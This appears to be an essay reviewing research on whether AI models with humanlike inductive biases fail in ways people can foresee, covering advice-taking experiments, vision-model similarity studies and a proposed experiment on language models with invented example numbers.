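Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, varied how humanlike a machine's mistakes were while keeping its accuracy the same. In one task, people judged from a photograph whether someone was over 21. The researchers first measured how many people got each of 50 faces right, then built artificial advisers and showed their advice to other people. The humanlike adviser was wrong about the faces that people found hardest, and the opposite adviser was wrong about the easiest ones. In other tasks, people predicted reoffending and the outcome of speed dates.

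People rated the humanlike advisers as more predictable, useful and accurate, and were more likely to change their answer when a humanlike adviser disagreed with them. These results support the argument's third step only indirectly, because participants rated how predictable an adviser seemed rather than forecasting its mistakes. The advisers also differed in whether they failed on easy or hard cases, which is different from following different rules.

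People can miss a failure by not foreseeing it or by not noticing it afterward, and humanlike mistakes are harder to notice. In one version of the age task, the humanlike adviser and the majority of people were each right on 38 of the 50 faces (76%). Since the adviser's 12 mistakes were on the faces people found hardest, it gave the same answer as the majority every time and couldn't correct any of the majority's mistakes. The opposite adviser disagreed with the majority on 24 faces and was right on 12 of those. People's accuracy improved slightly more with the opposite advisers, even though people were less willing to follow them. Making a model more humanlike could therefore reduce surprises while leaving more mistakes unnoticed.

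Making a model only somewhat more humanlike can also hurt people who project. He and colleagues show this with a mathematical model of delegation. As an invented example, suppose that the effort of making a decision yourself is as bad as 1 unit of harm, and that the harm from a bad choice is the square of its distance from your ideal. An AI system misses your ideal by 8 units, but you expect it to miss by only 15% of that, or 1.2. You expect a harm of 1.44, so you decide for yourself. A better system misses by 6, and you again expect 15% of that, or 0.9. The expected harm is now 0.81, so you delegate and suffer a harm of 36, which leaves you worse off than you were with the less accurate system.

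### Evidence from image recognition

Studies of vision models offer larger samples, but they usually measure whether a model and people find the same images similar, rather than which rule each prefers. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025), from Google DeepMind, describes photographs of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people say the starfish is the odd one out, while most vision models choose the cat because of features such as background color and texture. Similarity affects how a learner generalizes. If someone points to the cat and asks for another of the same kind, a model that groups the fox with the starfish may choose badly.

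Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, derive a surprising prediction about this kind of likeness. Imagine a teacher who describes a new object through comparisons, such as "it is more like a cat than a starfish". The student sees the opposite similarity in a fraction e of cases. In information theory, this is a channel that flips each bit with probability e, and each comparison carries

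1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

bits of usable information. The table shows how many more comparisons such a student needs than one who always agrees with the teacher.

| How often student and teacher disagree | Comparisons needed, relative to full agreement |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1 |
| 10% | 1.9 |
| 25% | 5.3 |
| 50% | No number is enough |
| 75% | 5.3 |
| 90% | 1.9 |
| 100% | 1 |

Sucholutsky and Griffiths predicted a U-shape, in which very humanlike and very unhumanlike models learn better from few examples than those in between. They reasoned that a student who nearly always disagrees with the teacher can learn well by reversing what the teacher says.

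They compared 491 vision models with more than 425,000 human similarity judgments and found such a pattern. They also tested the models on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that fool most vision models. By one measure of likeness to humans, the five most humanlike models labeled 60% of the photographs correctly, compared with 10% for the five closest to average likeness and 31% for the five least humanlike. The pattern was weaker across all the models. Distance from average likeness, in either direction, had a correlation of 0.11 to 0.24 with accuracy on these photographs after controlling for ordinary accuracy.

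The theory may not explain why the unhumanlike models did well. Reversing the teacher's comparisons helps only if a model disagrees with them more than half the time, so a model whose similarities are unrelated to people's would be at the bottom of the U. The BEiT models were very unhumanlike but learned well from few examples, perhaps because they organize images in a different and useful way. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that human preferences may not help in areas such as protein folding, where the useful patterns are geometric. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models* (2026) compared models with activity in the human visual cortex and found no U-shape, because models that generalized better were steadily more like the brain.

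An experiment that changes a model is stronger evidence than a correlation. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) adjusted a large model to match people's odd-one-out choices, used it to label many more images, and fine-tuned smaller models on those labels. Learning a category from a single image improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. Accuracy on ImageNet-A improved for every model, by up to 9.5 percentage points. Some of this gain could come from copying a larger model, since Sucholutsky and Griffiths noticed that such copying tends to improve both similarity to people and learning from few examples. Comparing smaller models trained on the large model's labels from before and after the adjustment would isolate the effect of similarity to people.

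Yang and colleagues took some of the photographs for their forecasting experiment from ImageNet-A. Their participants mostly failed to foresee the classifier's mistakes, and more humanlike models make fewer mistakes on photographs of this kind. Together, the studies suggest that more humanlike vision models have fewer failures of a kind that surprises people. But no study measured both people's forecasts and the models' failures across the same range of models.

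The connection is much weaker for deliberate attacks, in which someone changes an image too slightly for people to notice. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, compared 118 vision models on 106 tests. Average likeness to brain activity explained at most 13% of the variation in resistance to attacks. Average likeness to human behavior explained 7% for the weakest attack and had no significant relationship with resistance to stronger ones. Scores on many individual behavioral tests correlated negatively with resistance. Some of the best predictors were tests of whether a model recognizes objects by shape instead of texture.

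The type of similarity to humans matters for other outcomes too. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) examined how easily people can understand the features inside vision models. Whether a model focused on the same parts of an image as people do had no significant relationship with how easy its features were to understand. Grouping images into the same broad categories as people seemed to matter more than matching their judgments of fine visual detail. A single "humanlike" score could therefore mix helpful similarities with irrelevant ones.

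### Teaching an agent human biases

Kumar, Correa and colleagues gave reward-trained agents a more humanlike bias in *Using natural language and program abstractions to instill human inductive biases* (2022). The agents played a game on a four-by-four board, where they had to uncover every red square and as few white ones as possible. To find patterns people consider natural, the researchers covered one square at a time and asked people which color would make the board follow a very simple rule. Each answer changed the board the next person saw. For comparison, a small neural network produced boards with similar statistics but without the regularities people prefer.

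People did better on the human boards. An agent trained only with rewards did better on the network's boards, although all its training had been on human ones. The researchers then trained other agents to predict a numerical summary of a written description of each board while they learned the game. When people had written the descriptions, using ideas such as "an uneven U shape", the agents improved on human boards and got worse on the network's. When the descriptions listed the row and column of every red square, the agents improved on both kinds of board but still did better on the network's.

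So an agent can acquire a humanlike bias during reward training if something in the training reflects that bias. The bias also hurts performance where the human expectation is wrong. The agents were small networks that started with no knowledge of language, and the researchers didn't ask people to predict the agents' mistakes.

### What carries over to language models

A language model has been trained on a vast number of human descriptions, so it may have absorbed some of this bias before reward training begins. Kumar and colleagues' results don't show whether reward training would remove it. Ellis suggests a way to add it back, by training a small network on top of a language model to match people's judgments, without asking people to put their rules into words.

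The general lesson from vision probably carries over. A model that groups cases as people do should be more likely to extend a few examples in a way people expect. Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect that language models have similar gaps in how they organize broad categories, but they only tested this on images. There is less reason to expect effects of the same size, or a U-shape. Unlike a vision model, a language model learning a rule can also reason about the examples, which can change the rule it picks.

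A model's similarity to people is also specific to a subject. In Sucholutsky and Griffiths' study, similarity on photographs predicted learning from few examples best for everyday objects, less well for pictures of clothing, and least well for handwritten digits. By the same logic, a model's distance from people in the number game may be a poor predictor of surprises in its medical advice. An average over hundreds of unrelated experiments, such as the fit to Psych-201, would probably be an even worse predictor.

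### An experiment that could test the link

All the numbers in this example are invented. Researchers take one language model at four stages: the base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model early and late in reward training. A program creates 200 tasks. For each task, it picks a hidden rule at random, draws a few examples that fit the rule, and keeps the task only if other rules also fit those examples. Each task comes with two sets of new cases.

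The model and 100 people answer the first set, which shows the rules they prefer. Another 100 people forecast the model's answers to the second set, after seeing how that version of the model answered a few unrelated tasks. A third group answers the second set, and their error rate measures task difficulty. The two sets are separate so that a single odd answer doesn't count as both distance from people and a failure.

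Suppose one task gives the examples 66 and 78, and the answers to the first set reveal these preferences:

| | "Even numbers" | "Multiples of 6" | Other rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 25% | 10% |
| Base model | 60% | 25% | 15% |
| Late in reward training | 15% | 80% | 5% |

The model's distance from people is half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's row and the people's row. It is 0.05 for the base model and 0.55 late in reward training. In the second set, the task is to judge whether 70 fits the hidden rule. Forecasters give the late model a 70% chance of accepting the number, but the model rejects it. If the rule is "even numbers", the rejection is an error that the forecasters didn't foresee.

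If the hidden rule is "multiples of 6", the same answer is an unforeseen success. This outcome is more likely here, because the size principle favors "multiples of 6" by about ten to one if the program is equally likely to pick either rule. So a model whose biases are far from people's won't necessarily fail under this design, and it could even do better than people while surprising them.

The 200 tasks and four stages give 800 cases. Suppose half of them have a distance below 0.3 ("near") and half above it ("far"). The table shows two possible results, with the number of unforeseen failures in each group.

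| Task and model | Cases | Result A | Result B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, near people | 350 | 14 (4%) | 7 (2%) |
| Easy, far from people | 50 | 9 (18%) | 1 (2%) |
| Hard, near people | 50 | 4 (8%) | 11 (22%) |
| Hard, far from people | 350 | 69 (20%) | 77 (22%) |
| All near | 400 | 18 (4.5%) | 18 (4.5%) |
| All far | 400 | 78 (19.5%) | 78 (19.5%) |

In both results, unforeseen failures are more than four times as common when the model's biases are far from people's. In result A, the difference remains among tasks of similar difficulty, so distance helps predict these failures beyond what difficulty alone predicts. In result B, the difference disappears among tasks of similar difficulty, because the model's biases are usually far from people's on hard tasks, which produce more unforeseen failures anyway.

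A regression makes the same comparison without dividing the cases into groups:

log-odds of an unforeseen failure = a + b × distance + c × difficulty + d × model accuracy

The accuracy measure should come from separate tasks with enough examples to leave only one plausible rule. If it came from the ambiguous tasks, controlling for it could remove part of the effect of choosing a different rule. If b is 3, raising the distance from 0.05 to 0.55 multiplies the odds of an unforeseen failure by about 4.5. If b is close to zero, distance adds little to what difficulty and accuracy predict. Replacing the difficulty term with a separate constant for each task would make the test stricter, because b would then depend only on changes within each task between training stages.

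Training stages differ in more than how far the model's biases are from people's, so the researchers should also change that distance directly. They could fine-tune one copy of the model on human rule choices and another on equally accurate answers that follow less humanlike rules. If the first copy has fewer unforeseen failures at the same overall accuracy, the distance itself probably contributes to such failures.

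If b is near zero, the forecasts would also show which step of the argument is wrong. In the example, the forecasters' 70% is close to the 65% of people who prefer "even numbers" and far from the late model's 15%, as expected if people project their own preferences onto the model. If forecasts followed the model's preferences instead, people would have learned how it differs from them, and even a large distance would cause few surprises. If people did project but b was near zero, the model's unhumanlike rules would be failing no more often than its humanlike ones.
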